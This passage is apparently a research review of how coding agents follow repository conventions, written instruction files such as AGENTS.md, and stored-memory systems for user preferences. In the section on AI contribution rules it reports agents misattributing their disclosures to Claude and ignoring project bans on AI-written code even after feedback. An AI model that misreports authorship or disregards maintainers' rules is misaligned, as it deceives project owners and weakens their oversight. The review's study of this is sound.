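Agents do less well in studies of longer work. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed agents through several rounds of development on the same repository. The agents read 83.6% of the relevant code in the first round and 35.4% in the fifth. Giving them the complete source of earlier implementations barely helped, which suggests that access wasn't the main problem. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) also found that agents often ignore existing code and write duplicate logic. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites work by Watanabe and colleagues in which agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project) needed substantial revision to meet the project's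 conventions.

These findings are compatible with the near-perfect imitation in the endpoint experiments, because copying the style of a nearby file is easier than discovering that a distant file already contains the function you need. Zhu and colleagues also gave their agents one short job and at most a few relevant files, so the agents had little time to stop looking at existing code. Their results probably overstate how well agents follow conventions late in a long project.

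### What developers want from an agent

Whether agents *should* favour local code depends on what their users want. For *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) collected 91 files, each from a different project, of standing rules that engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. They grouped the rules into 15 behaviours, then interviewed 15 experienced engineers at the same company.

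Some of the rules call for the behaviour seen in the endpoint experiments. Under one headed "Follow Local Style", the agent should match the patterns and names in the code it is editing, and this "takes precedence over general style guides". Under another, the agent should inspect the other tools in a directory and copy their approaches. Dong and colleagues call this behaviour learning by example. They list inferring intent from context separately, and their example is a rule that the agent should work out what a test is for from its name if the user hasn't described it.

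Engineers in the interviews expected agents to need more than code to learn some conventions. One said that learning team norms about coding patterns takes time or conversations with senior people. Another wanted an agent to learn from his review comments on about 1,500 changes. Such comments can include the reason for a convention, which the finished code usually lacks.

All of this comes from one company, and the researchers don't report what share of the files contain the local-style rule. Engineers may have written these rules because the agent wasn't following local style well enough by default. Still, putting local habits ahead of a general guide makes sense for a mature codebase, where someone asking for a small change usually doesn't want to change the project's style. The rule doesn't settle how local habits should rank against other kinds of instructions.

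### RepoNorm looks for counterexamples

An agent that copies the nearest file never has to decide how far a convention extends. RepoNorm, a system that He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, tries to settle this before any task begins. It represents a norm as

$$n = (r, s, c, e)$$

where $r$ is the rule, $s$ the files it covers, $c$ the condition that triggers it and $e$ any exception.

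Some conventions are already written down. RepoNorm turns the sentence "For new tests, use pytest" into the rule "use pytest", which applies only in the tests folder and only when someone is adding a new test. A separate check compares the result with the original sentence. It would catch a version that required pytest for all existing tests, because the sentence covers only new ones.

For unwritten norms, the system has to form a hypothesis and test it. He and colleagues illustrate this with Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates, whose filters are functions that transform a value:

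1. A language model notices that the filters `first` and `random` both return a special "undefined" value when their input is empty. It proposes that every filter that reduces a sequence to a single value does this.
2. The system searches the code for functions to which the rule might apply and inspects them, or a sample if there are too many. It labels each one as support, a counterexample, irrelevant or unclear.
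3. `last`, `min` and `max` support the rule. But `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string.
4. The system narrows the rule to filters that *select* an element from their input, and checks again.

RepoNorm also doesn't count agreement between `min` and `max` as two independent pieces of evidence, because they share a helper function. This is a practical version of the correction for copied handlers in the previous section. If a specific question remains, the system searches the project's Git history, its record of past changes. For Jinja, it found that developers had kept the same behaviour when they moved an existing asynchronous version of `first` into the same file as the ordinary one. The system can't accept or reject a norm based on history alone.

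A final check then accepts the norm, rejects it or marks it for review. Accepted norms go into text files organized by the folders they apply to. Each norm is stored with its evidence and a label that marks it as a requirement, a recommendation or just an observed practice. The coding agent decides which files to read.

He et al. tested this on 121 tasks from six Python projects, with three relatively small models. They compiled 160 norms relevant to the tasks and measured the average share of applicable norms that the solutions met. The table shows this average without and with RepoNorm.

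| Norms | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% → 73% | 64% → 69% | 58% → 63% |
| Contribution: tests, documentation, changelogs, style and similar | 34% → 49% | 32% → 43% | 25% → 33% |
| Behaviour of the code, including compatibility | 96% → 96% | 95% → 94% | 88% → 90% |
| Not fully stated in the task description | 52% → 61% | 50% → 56% | 43% → 50% |

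Nearly all of the improvement is in contribution norms, which also had the most room to improve. In one Jinja task, an agent without RepoNorm wrote a solution that passed all 171 functional checks but didn't add the changelog entry that the contribution guide requires. It couldn't have learned that requirement by imitating nearby filters. The models already met most behavioural norms, which a correct implementation tends to satisfy. He and colleagues didn't test the parts of their system separately, so these gains may come mainly from collecting rules that were already written down.

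The researchers also gave the agents general, automatically generated descriptions of each project, but these changed overall compliance by less than two percentage points in either direction.

RepoNorm's norms were fairly accurate but far from complete. In a sample of 300, another model judged 86% of them to be correct in every field, and two human reviewers mostly agreed with its judgments. However, the accepted norms fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference norms. A version that accepted more candidates raised this to 84, but accuracy fell to 75%. Coding with RepoNorm also took about a third more tokens. Even with RepoNorm, only 10, 6 and 2 of 121 solutions from the three models passed every test and met every applicable norm, compared with 4, 3 and 1 without it.

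### Accidents, workarounds and half-finished migrations

Even an accurate description of current practice can be a bad guide, because code records what people chose but seldom why. When Naturalize suggested renaming a variable from `e` to `t` in JUnit, a testing framework, the developers replied that the project should consistently use `e`. Allamanis and colleagues then showed them the places in their code that had led to the suggestion, and the developers changed the names there. An agent imitating those places would have spread a habit that the developers considered a mistake once they noticed it.

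Showing the developers the evidence and letting them correct it helped. The usual remedy of adding more examples wouldn't solve this problem, because the examples themselves are wrong.

*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) points out that old systems often contain ugly workarounds, such as delay loops or seemingly redundant checks, for undocumented quirks or rare timing faults. An agent can mistake such a delay for clutter and delete it, or copy it into new code that doesn't need it. Deleting it risks bringing back a bug that nobody remembers, while copying it usually just makes the new code somewhat slower and less clear. Without further evidence, it makes sense for an agent to leave odd code in place but not imitate it in new code.

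A comment that explains why code exists can show which new code needs the same treatment. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, repairs certain malformed characters before passing text to its encoder, and a comment explains why. He et al. inferred from this comment that any new path to the same encoder also needs the repair. In their test, an agent added a new path without the repair and still passed all 18 functional checks.

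Half-finished migrations may be the hardest case, because every file an agent sees is deliberate, but some follow an obsolete convention. Suppose the team with the endpoint project is moving from `project_id` to `projectId`. If it has converted the create and update files for tasks, the placement results suggest that Sonnet will write the new endpoint in the old style, as it did in all 15 runs. If the team started with the list file instead, Sonnet will probably use the new style. If it converted all the project endpoints first, all four agents will probably keep the old style for tasks, as they did in all 60 runs of the matching condition.

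The team's intentions are the same in these cases. The current files don't even show which way the code is changing, since a half-finished move from `projectId` to `project_id` would leave the same mixture as a move in the other direction. Git history can show which style is newer, and RepoNorm has a category for past changes that retire or replace a practice. But the newer style could also come from a colleague who didn't know the convention, or from an agent. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes a developer who complained that an agent avoids changing existing structure even when it wrote that structure itself.

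When a codebase contains two styles, an up-to-date instruction from the team would show which one to follow more reliably than further study of the files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examines what happens when written instructions and code disagree. Without an instruction, the agent can at least report that it found two styles and which one it followed. The prompt that OpenAI recommends asks for an explanation only when the agent departs from existing conventions, so an agent that copied the old style in a half-finished migration would have no reason to mention its choice.

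## Do written instruction files make agents do what a team wants?

In the endpoint experiments, one written rule changed what the agents did in almost every run. But the rule covered only one choice and explicitly took precedence over the existing code. A real `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` covers far more, and much of its content has little to do with preferences.

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public repositories. The median length ranged from 336 words for Codex to 535 for GitHub Copilot, another coding agent. They then read 332 of the files and sorted the contents into 16 categories. These are the six most common, along with two that developers seldom include:

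| Category | Typical content | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How to run the tests | 76% |
| Implementation details | Coding style and other guidance on writing code | 71% |
| Architecture | Main components and design principles | 68% |
| Development process | Workflow, such as how to use Git | 65% |
| Build and run | Commands for compiling and starting the program | 63% |
| System overview | What the project is for | 59% |
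| Security | Vulnerabilities and safe practices | 15% |
| Performance | Speed and possible optimizations | 15% |

Most instruction files mix facts an agent needs whatever the team prefers, such as the command that runs the tests, with the team's preferences, such as a naming rule. So a file can work in more than one sense. Researchers have measured whether the agent solves the task, how much time and money it uses, and whether it follows the stated conventions. A file can improve one of these outcomes without changing the others.

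### Solving the task

Most coding benchmarks use repositories that have no instruction files, so Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built a new one for *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. It has 138 Python tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had already written such a file. Each agent attempted each task without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file a model generated using the agent's own setup command. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

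| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| **Average** | **59.6** | **57.8** | **62.0** |

Developer-written files raised the average by about two points and model-written files lowered it by about two, but both changes could easily be chance. The four-point gap between the two kinds of file is less likely to be chance (p = 0.038). The result became known in a stronger form after The Decoder's *Context files for coding agents often don't help* reported that generated files tend to lower success rates. The current version of the paper finds no significant effect, either in this test or on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard benchmark built from real GitHub issues.

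Generated files may have performed poorly because they repeat what the agent could read elsewhere. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues generated the files, then deleted the rest of each project's documentation and ran three of the four agents again. This time, model-written files raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' own. The generated files had probably kept some of the deleted information, so the result supports this explanation. It also suggests that a generated file is most useful in a project with little documentation.

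Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code solved 53% of its runs without a file and 56% with one. Codex solved 59% without and 57% with. A third condition, in which agents could look up topic files as needed, did no better. But Khatri calculates that, with only 17 tasks, the experiment would miss a true effect of 30 percentage points more than 40% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take at least 120 tasks.

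Khatri examined runs that failed only one to four tests, since these seemed most likely to succeed with one more piece of information. In one, the task required code that refreshes a login token proactively, but the agent wrote code that retries after a failure. In another, the agent built the whole required optimization but introduced a bug. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill rather than knowledge of the project. Khatri also reran two of these near misses with and without the project's real instruction file, and adding it never turned a failure into a pass.

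### Time and money

In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, model-written files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks. Developer-written files raised it by about 19%. The agents did more work, running more tests and searching and reading more files, partly because they followed the instructions. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Many files included an overview of the codebase, but this didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

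Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found what looks like the opposite. They had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the project's `AGENTS.md`. With the file, the median running time fell 29%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds. The median number of tokens the model wrote fell 17%, but the median total hardly changed, because most of the tokens an agent uses are ones it reads. They inspected 50 of the results to rule out empty or trivial changes but didn't test whether the code was correct, so some of the faster runs may also have been worse.

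Both findings can be true. Lulla and colleagues measured time on changes of at most 100 lines, and they chose files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues measured cost and the number of steps on often larger tasks. Neither result supports a general claim that instruction files make agents cheaper or more expensive.

A case from Khatri's experiment shows how much a file's effect depends on its contents. The file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the time per attempt fell from about 45 minutes to about 34. This covers only a handful of tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact, but it is plausible that the warning led the agent to run the suite less often. In a project with a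 fast test suite, the instruction file there did not save time in this way.

### Do agents follow the rules?

The largest study of compliance uses work that agents did in real projects. For *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, researchers took 621 versions of instruction files from 268 repositories and matched them with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made while those versions were in force. The method had three steps:

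1. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions. It judged 6,552 of them to be explicit, to call for a concrete action, and to be checkable from the files in a commit. "Run the linter" fails the last condition, because the finished code doesn't show whether anyone ran it.
2. For each of the 6,552, another model wrote up to ten scripts to check compliance, along with examples of commits that did and didn't comply. The researchers kept a script only if it classified at least two pairs of examples correctly and another script largely agreed with it.
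3. They ran the surviving scripts on the agents' commits. For 2,053 instructions, there was at least one commit that touched a relevant type of file.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 60% of the commits to which it applied. The table shows the larger categories.

| Kind of instruction | Instructions checked | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 70% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 64% |
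| Documentation | 340 | 60% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56% |
| Testing | 270 | 49% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38% |
| Development process | 50 | 34% |

Only the difference between the implementation details and testing categories held up in every statistical check. The average also describes few individual instructions, since agents followed 54% of them every time and 37% never. Some of this split is due to small samples, as half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits. But even among instructions with at least five, 86% were either always or never followed.

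The split may also come partly from faulty scripts. When one of the researchers checked 94 of the accepted scripts by hand, 27 measured something other than what the instruction asked for. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a literal requirement. A script that requires one particular filename will report a violation in almost every commit, so agents may be following some of the "never followed" instructions. Other errors inflate measured compliance, because many scripts report success when they find nothing to check. The 60% figure is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

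The study doesn't compare agents with and without the files, which is a bigger problem for judging whether the files work. An agent that gives its Python functions lowercase names may be following the file, or it might have chosen those names without it.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) makes that comparison for a narrower set of rules. Many open-source projects now have policies for contributions written with AI. Some ban them, and others require contributors to disclose the use of AI, run certain checks or leave a step to a human. The benchmark has 106 tasks from 49 repositories with such policies. On their own, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. The researchers then copied the rule into `AGENTS.md`, which the agent software loads automatically. Each cell in the table gives compliance before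 and after this change, with about 25 to 30 runs behind each figure.

| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 23% → 20% | 17% → 60% | 40% → 76% | 37% → 77% |
| Run the required checks | 54% → 46% | 4% → 8% | 92% → 92% | 42% → 42% |
| Don't contribute AI-written code | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

Putting the disclosure rule in the file made three of the four agents much more likely to disclose. In some of the remaining failures, DeepSeek and GPT-5.3-Codex made a disclosure but credited their work to Claude. Putting the checks in the file had almost no effect on whether agents ran them. Agents almost never obeyed the ban, perhaps because obeying it means not doing what the user has just asked for.

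### Hidden tests that accept either choice

An instruction file may be valuable to a team even if it doesn't help agents solve more benchmark tasks. A benchmark's tests usually can't cover everything the team wants, because a fair test has to accept any correct solution.

Gloaguen and colleagues told the model that wrote their tests to avoid tests that depend on incidental choices, such as variable names or the wording of messages, unless the task description specified them. They also reviewed the tests by hand and loosened those for 25 of the 138 tasks. For example, one test had required a particular error message when somebody tried to evaluate a library, and the edited version required only that the command fail. This makes the benchmark fairer, since an agent can't guess the exact wording. It also means that an agent gets the same score whether it uses or ignores a team's preferred wording.

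In the endpoint experiments, a success rate based only on the hidden tests would not have shown the effect of the written rule.

Some tests do depend on a project's conventions. Khatri used the tests developers wrote for the original change, which can be stricter than tests designed for a benchmark. So the success rates partly reflect preferences, but they are a poor way to detect them.

In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents' code passed tests and how often it followed project rules, using the same runs for both. They turned 823 mandatory rules from the developer documentation of 12 Python projects into automatic checks, then applied them to agents' work on 500 SWE-bench tasks. One agent's solution for Django, a web framework, passed every test but used `assertTrue` where Django's guidelines require `assertIs`.

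In the baseline condition, agents received a prompt with the address of the project's guidelines and an instruction to look there first. In the other condition, they received a file listing the rules and an instruction to read it. The table shows results for the simpler of the two agent programs in the study.

| Model | Tasks solved | Applicable rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% → 77.6% | 51.8% → 67.6% |
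| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80.2% → 81.2% | 53.9% → 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93.4% → 92.6% | 61.3% → 67.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.6% → 74.0% | 55.9% → 56.9% |

Across both programs, the list raised the share of rules followed from 57% to 66% but changed the share of tasks solved by less than a percentage point, so the middle column alone doesn't show the file's effect. Kimi is the exception in the last column because it opened the file in only 43% of its runs. In the other agent program, it opened the file in 91% of runs, and compliance rose by five points.

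The list differs from an ordinary `AGENTS.md`, which is usually shorter and loads automatically, so the gain might be larger or smaller in practice. The checks are also imperfect, though two experienced engineers accepted 87% of those they reviewed. Still, the experiment shows that instructions can be valuable even when they don't help agents solve more tasks. It doesn't show that any particular file is worth having. A generated overview that states no preferences may have no benefit to offset its extra cost.

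### Which rules are worth writing down

Dang and colleagues also found that including rules in the file helped most with rules about Git and commit messages. In the simpler program, the list raised compliance with these rules from 60% to 87%, compared with 84% to 85% for rules about programming style. Models already write fairly conventional code, so a rule that asks for it changes little. Conventions for commit messages are more arbitrary. Django requires an issue number in the message and Flask, another web framework, prohibits one, so no general habit will satisfy both.

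In the endpoint project, a line that says "use numeric identifiers" would also be wasted if the project were otherwise empty, because agents choose numbers anyway, while "use string identifiers" would change the result. This is a good reason to follow Gloaguen and colleagues' advice to limit the file to requirements that the project's existing documentation doesn't cover, such as unusual conventions. Some of the 54% of instructions that agents always follow in real projects probably aren't useful either, because they describe what the agent would have done without being told.

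Developers tend to let these files grow. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that a typical update to a `CLAUDE.md` adds 57 words, while the median deletion is under 15 words for each of the three agents. Every added line takes up space in the context window, and some of the older lines will be out of date.

The agents in Dang and colleagues' experiment broke about a third of the rules that applied, even when they had the full list. When a program can check a rule, telling the agent that it has broken the rule helps. Yang and colleagues sent agents a single message that named the violated clause. In at least 90% of the runs where the agent had skipped the required checks, it then ran them. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had almost never run them unprompted, did so in all 27 of its runs. A team could automate that kind of message. The same feedback seldom worked for bans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew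 its contribution in 7 of 30 cases, and GPT-5.5 in none. Yang and colleagues recommend that projects enforce bans outside the agent, for example with a check that blocks the change or a mandatory human review.

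## How do past conversations, documents and edits become stored preferences?

People write instruction files on purpose, but most stored memories are by-products of other work. A user makes a remark or corrects a draft, and the system later turns it into a note. This usually takes five steps: deciding what to record, writing it down, merging it with older notes or revising them, retrieving it for a new task, and adding it to the model's input. Any step can lose who said something, when, in what setting or how firmly.

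In an invented case from the endpoint project, a developer types in March, "The mobile team would rather have string ids, so I think we should use them for new endpoints until they've tested the app."

| Step | What the system has afterwards | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The remark, marked as a preference | The rest of the discussion, including a doubt the developer raised earlier |
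| Write | "User wants string ids for new endpoints until the app is tested" | The mobile team, the "I think" and the date |
| Merge | "Prefers string ids in API responses" | The limits to new endpoints and to the test period |
| Retrieve | The same line, which matches a request made in September | A separate note from May that the app passed its tests |
| Insert | The same line, under the heading "User preferences" | Any sign that a model wrote it |

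The September request is for an internal report that no phone app will read, but the agent gives it string identifiers anyway. The merge was the only clear mistake, and it would have looked reasonable if the developer had asked for strings a few more times.

A system can keep some of this information outside the note. For agents that run on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session a memory came from. Someone who checked the log could trace the note back to the March conversation.

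### Deciding what to record

The system has to choose what to record before anyone can tell what later tasks will need. When ChatGPT's saved memories launched in April 2024, the model wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user typing "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". This avoids storing passing remarks but misses many preferences, because people rarely announce them. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares the result to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Claude Code relies more on the model's judgment of whether information will be useful in a future conversation, so some sessions produce no notes.

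Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports several experiments on this choice. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, describes them in detail. In one experiment, Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files, including one for every battle and every item it picked up, and had earned one of the badges that mark progress. Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus one top-level file, and had earned four badges.

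Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so the comparison doesn't show that keeping fewer notes improves play. But Sonnet's notes did hinder it. They went out of date as the game changed, and Sonnet spent more and more of its effort on them. At one point it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without moving in the game. Fable 5 recorded only what the game wouldn't show it later, such as its plans, and left out the player's money and position, which the screen displays every turn.

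The same test is useful for preferences. A note that a project uses numeric identifiers is mostly redundant because the agent can check the code, and the note can become outdated when the code changes. A decision to stop using numeric identifiers next month is worth recording because the code doesn't contain it.

Anthropic also tested how much guidance the models need, using a benchmark called CL-Bench. An agent answers a series of database questions, learns the correct answer after each one, and can leave notes for its later sessions. 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), a Korean account of the report, gives Claude Opus 5.5's average score as 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 benefited even when told only that a memory folder existed, but both lost most of that benefit when given a rule to record only failures. A system that learned only from a user's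 complaints might have a similar gap, since it would never record what the user was happy with.

The models also differed in how they recorded certainty. Sonnet 4.6 stored lists of untested guesses, Opus 4.7 marked which facts it had checked, and most of Opus 5's entries gave a rule and the reason for believing it. Guesses about preferences are harder to check, because users seldom confirm or reject them, whereas the benchmark supplies a correct answer after every question.

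### Writing a preference from an edit

Users also reveal preferences when they fix a draft. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, call this setting PRELUDE. In round $t$, the user supplies a context $x_t$, such as an article to summarize. The agent writes a draft $y_t$, and the user edits it into $y'_t$. The agent's goal over $T$ rounds is to minimize the total amount of editing:

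$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t,\,y'_t)$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ is the smallest number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. Gao and colleagues assume that a hidden preference drives the edits, that words can describe it, and that it may vary with the context. Their algorithm, CIPHER, tries to write that description:

1. Convert the new context into a list of numbers that represents its content, and find the most similar past contexts (one or five in the experiments).
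2. Have a language model combine the preferences stored with those contexts into one description.
3. Write the draft using that description, and let the user edit it.
4. If the user changed very little, store the same description with the new context. Otherwise, ask the model what preference would best explain the edits, and store its answer.

Without the check in step 4, a model asked to explain why the user made no edits would conclude that the user has no preference, even when the user left the draft alone because it already suited them.

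The researchers tested CIPHER over 200 rounds with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user's preferences depended on the source of the text: bullet points for Wikipedia articles, for example, and a tweet with emojis for scientific paper abstracts. The agent wasn't given the source and had to infer from the text which preference applied. The table shows the total amount of editing in tokens, using the best version of any method that had several.

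| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference, inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits supplied as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. It also processed much less text than supplying old edits as examples would, because a description is shorter than a pair of drafts. Applying one general preference to every text made summaries worse than no learning, because the user wanted five different styles for different texts.

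CIPHER didn't fully separate the contexts either. In round 193, its description of the preferences for paper abstracts still included bullet points, which the simulated user wanted only for Wikipedia articles. On summaries, its descriptions were closest to the correct preference about half the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Real users are harder to learn from than simulated ones. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran simplified versions of these methods with a simulated user and with 30 people. The simulated user's drafts improved after a single edit. For the human participants, supplying past edits as examples produced no significant improvement across ten summaries. Keeping a running list of inferred preferences did produce a significant improvement, but that group had only eight people, who all seemed to be just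 cutting sentences. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method was worth the extra computation.

The study is weak evidence against CIPHER itself because it left out the search for similar contexts, used GPT-4o, and excluded many participants. It is stronger evidence about why edits are hard to interpret. In one case, the model correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't record either length, and later summaries were no shorter. The inferred preferences also included little about which parts people had removed or why. An unedited draft could mean that the user liked it or that they couldn't be bothered to change it.

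People who edit a draft may also settle for something they would never have written themselves. Existing documents avoid this problem, at least if the user wrote them without an assistant. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes PROSE, a method by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues that extends PRELUDE to infer preferences from samples of a user's writing. A system that learns this way still needs information about who each sample was written for, because someone's emails to their manager are a poor guide to how they write to friends.

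Storing a preference in words lets the user correct it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) described people's inferred preferences to them in experiments on moral dilemmas and film choices, each with about 450 participants. The participants' corrections made predictions of their other choices more accurate.

### Separating habits from statements

Once the system has a description, it still has to record what kind of evidence supports it. VISAGENT, a voice system that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VISAGENT*, built for China's 114 telephone hotline, keeps three kinds of memory:

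- **Explicit preferences**, which the user stated as generally applicable
- **Behavioural preferences**, which the system inferred from repeated choices
- **Context**, such as a current travel plan or a recent booking

In Wang and colleagues' example, a caller asks for a hotel room in Suzhou for one night in October, with a king-size bed, near the industrial park, for no more than 600 yuan and preferably with breakfast. The caller books a room for 430 yuan, and the system writes a summary of the request, the booking and the outcome.

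After several such bookings, the behavioural memory lists a king-size bed, breakfast and a typical budget of up to 600 yuan. The Suzhou booking goes into context memory. Although the caller explicitly asked for a king-size bed, the explicit memory stays empty because they asked for it for one night and never said they always want one.

This separation would have helped with the March remark about string identifiers, which belongs in context memory. But it doesn't explain why a habit exists. The caller's employer might set the 600-yuan limit, for example, in which case the limit doesn't indicate what the caller would spend on a holiday. The design is a reasonable proposal, but Wang and colleagues don't yet have enough interaction data to evaluate the memory service.

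Some evidence suggests that people's stated preferences can differ from their behaviour. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people chose between situations in which they might want help with a draft. They ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it didn't predict their choices, whereas the effort of writing did. Predictions based on what they said were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their behaviour. The difference is small, but a system that merged statements and behaviour into one note would hide the disagreement between them.

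### Revising notes in the background

ChatGPT originally had no good way to revise a saved memory after the conversation in which it wrote it. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through a user's past chats and writes memories from them. It can pick up preferences that users mention without asking ChatGPT to remember them. OpenAI says this first version was never good enough to work alone, so it ran alongside the saved memories. In June 2026, the company introduced a rebuilt version as the basis of ChatGPT's memory.

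OpenAI compared the three generations on its own tests of three abilities:

| Test | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Recall | The answer correctly uses a fact from an earlier chat, such as which camera the user owns |
| Following preferences | The answer fits a known preference, such as vegetarian meal ideas for a vegetarian |
| Staying current | The answer allows for time that has passed, such as a trip that has ended |

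OpenAI reports that the rebuilt version is better at recalling facts and applying preferences, and that dreaming brings "a substantial lift" in staying current. The improvement in staying current makes sense because a process that runs between conversations can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" without waiting for the user to bring it up. But if the user cancelled the trip and never told ChatGPT, the update would introduce a new error by replacing a plan with a record of a trip that never happened.

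These tests score only the final answer, so they don't show which of the five steps failed when an answer is wrong. OpenAI's examples also all involve memories relevant to the request. A system could do well on them and still mention the user's diet when it's irrelevant, which is one reason to look at independent benchmarks as well.

Anthropic calls a similar process "dreaming", and its Pokémon experiment includes an example of dreaming correcting an error. Claude had noted that a building it used as a landmark was east of a mountain when it was to the west, so it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain. It fell back to an earlier part of the route three times and never reached the next city. The researchers then ran dreaming on the folder that contained the error. Claude compared its notes with its session transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected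 note, it crossed the mountain and reached the city.

This is only one case, but it shows why the original record matters. CIPHER stores the inferred preference and a numerical representation of the context, but not the edits. VISAGENT doesn't keep full conversations as long-term memory, and Claude Code eventually deletes old transcripts. If the March conversation is gone, dreaming can't recover the words "until they've tested the app".

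An agent that keeps outdated notes can perform worse than one with no memory. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added notes scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

But merging notes can also destroy information. In another of Anthropic's experiments, several agents summarized the terms of a set of contracts in one shared table and overwrote one another's entries. A legal brief based on their notes covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Coverage rose after Anthropic had Claude revise the instructions so that a single agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted its terms word for word. Quoting preferences word for word would take little space. The developer's remark about string identifiers is only 23 words long, and storing it beside the summary would preserve the mention of the mobile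 team, the "I think" and the time limit.

### Finding the note and putting it in front of the model

Claude Code stores its automatic memory as plain text notes on the user's machine, where the user can read them in a text editor. Each repository has its own folder, with an index called `MEMORY.md` and separate files for details, such as `debugging.md` or `api-conventions.md`.

This arrangement automatically preserves part of each note's context, because a note about one project's identifiers won't appear in another project. It can also make a preference narrower than the user intended. Anthropic gives "always use pnpm, not npm" as an example of a request that Claude saves to automatic memory. The saved preference then applies only to one repository on one machine. A user who wants it to apply to every project has to put it in their personal `CLAUDE.md`.

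To benefit from a stored preference, the agent also has to open the right file, which older models often failed to do. In the database experiment, Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so about nine times in ten. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and to test its guesses nearly doubled its score.

Relevant notes are harder to find in a larger collection. Anthropic had Claude build a wiki, a set of linked pages organized by topic, from about 350,000 internal files of a software company it had acquired. On 25 questions about the company, Claude met 53% of the grading criteria using search alone, 48% using the wiki alone and 61% using both. Using both also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. The questions were about facts, so the results are only indirect evidence about preferences. The wiki didn't help on a legal task where a search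 could usually find the answer in a single document. On another task, Claude turned ten documents into 68 pages that took up 1.77 times as much space.

The last step is to insert the memory into the model's input. If it is loaded at the start of every session, the agent doesn't have to search for it or even know that it exists. But this uses tokens each time and brings any error in the memory into every session. According to 机器之心, much of dreaming therefore consists of keeping this top layer short by moving details into other files and linking to them.

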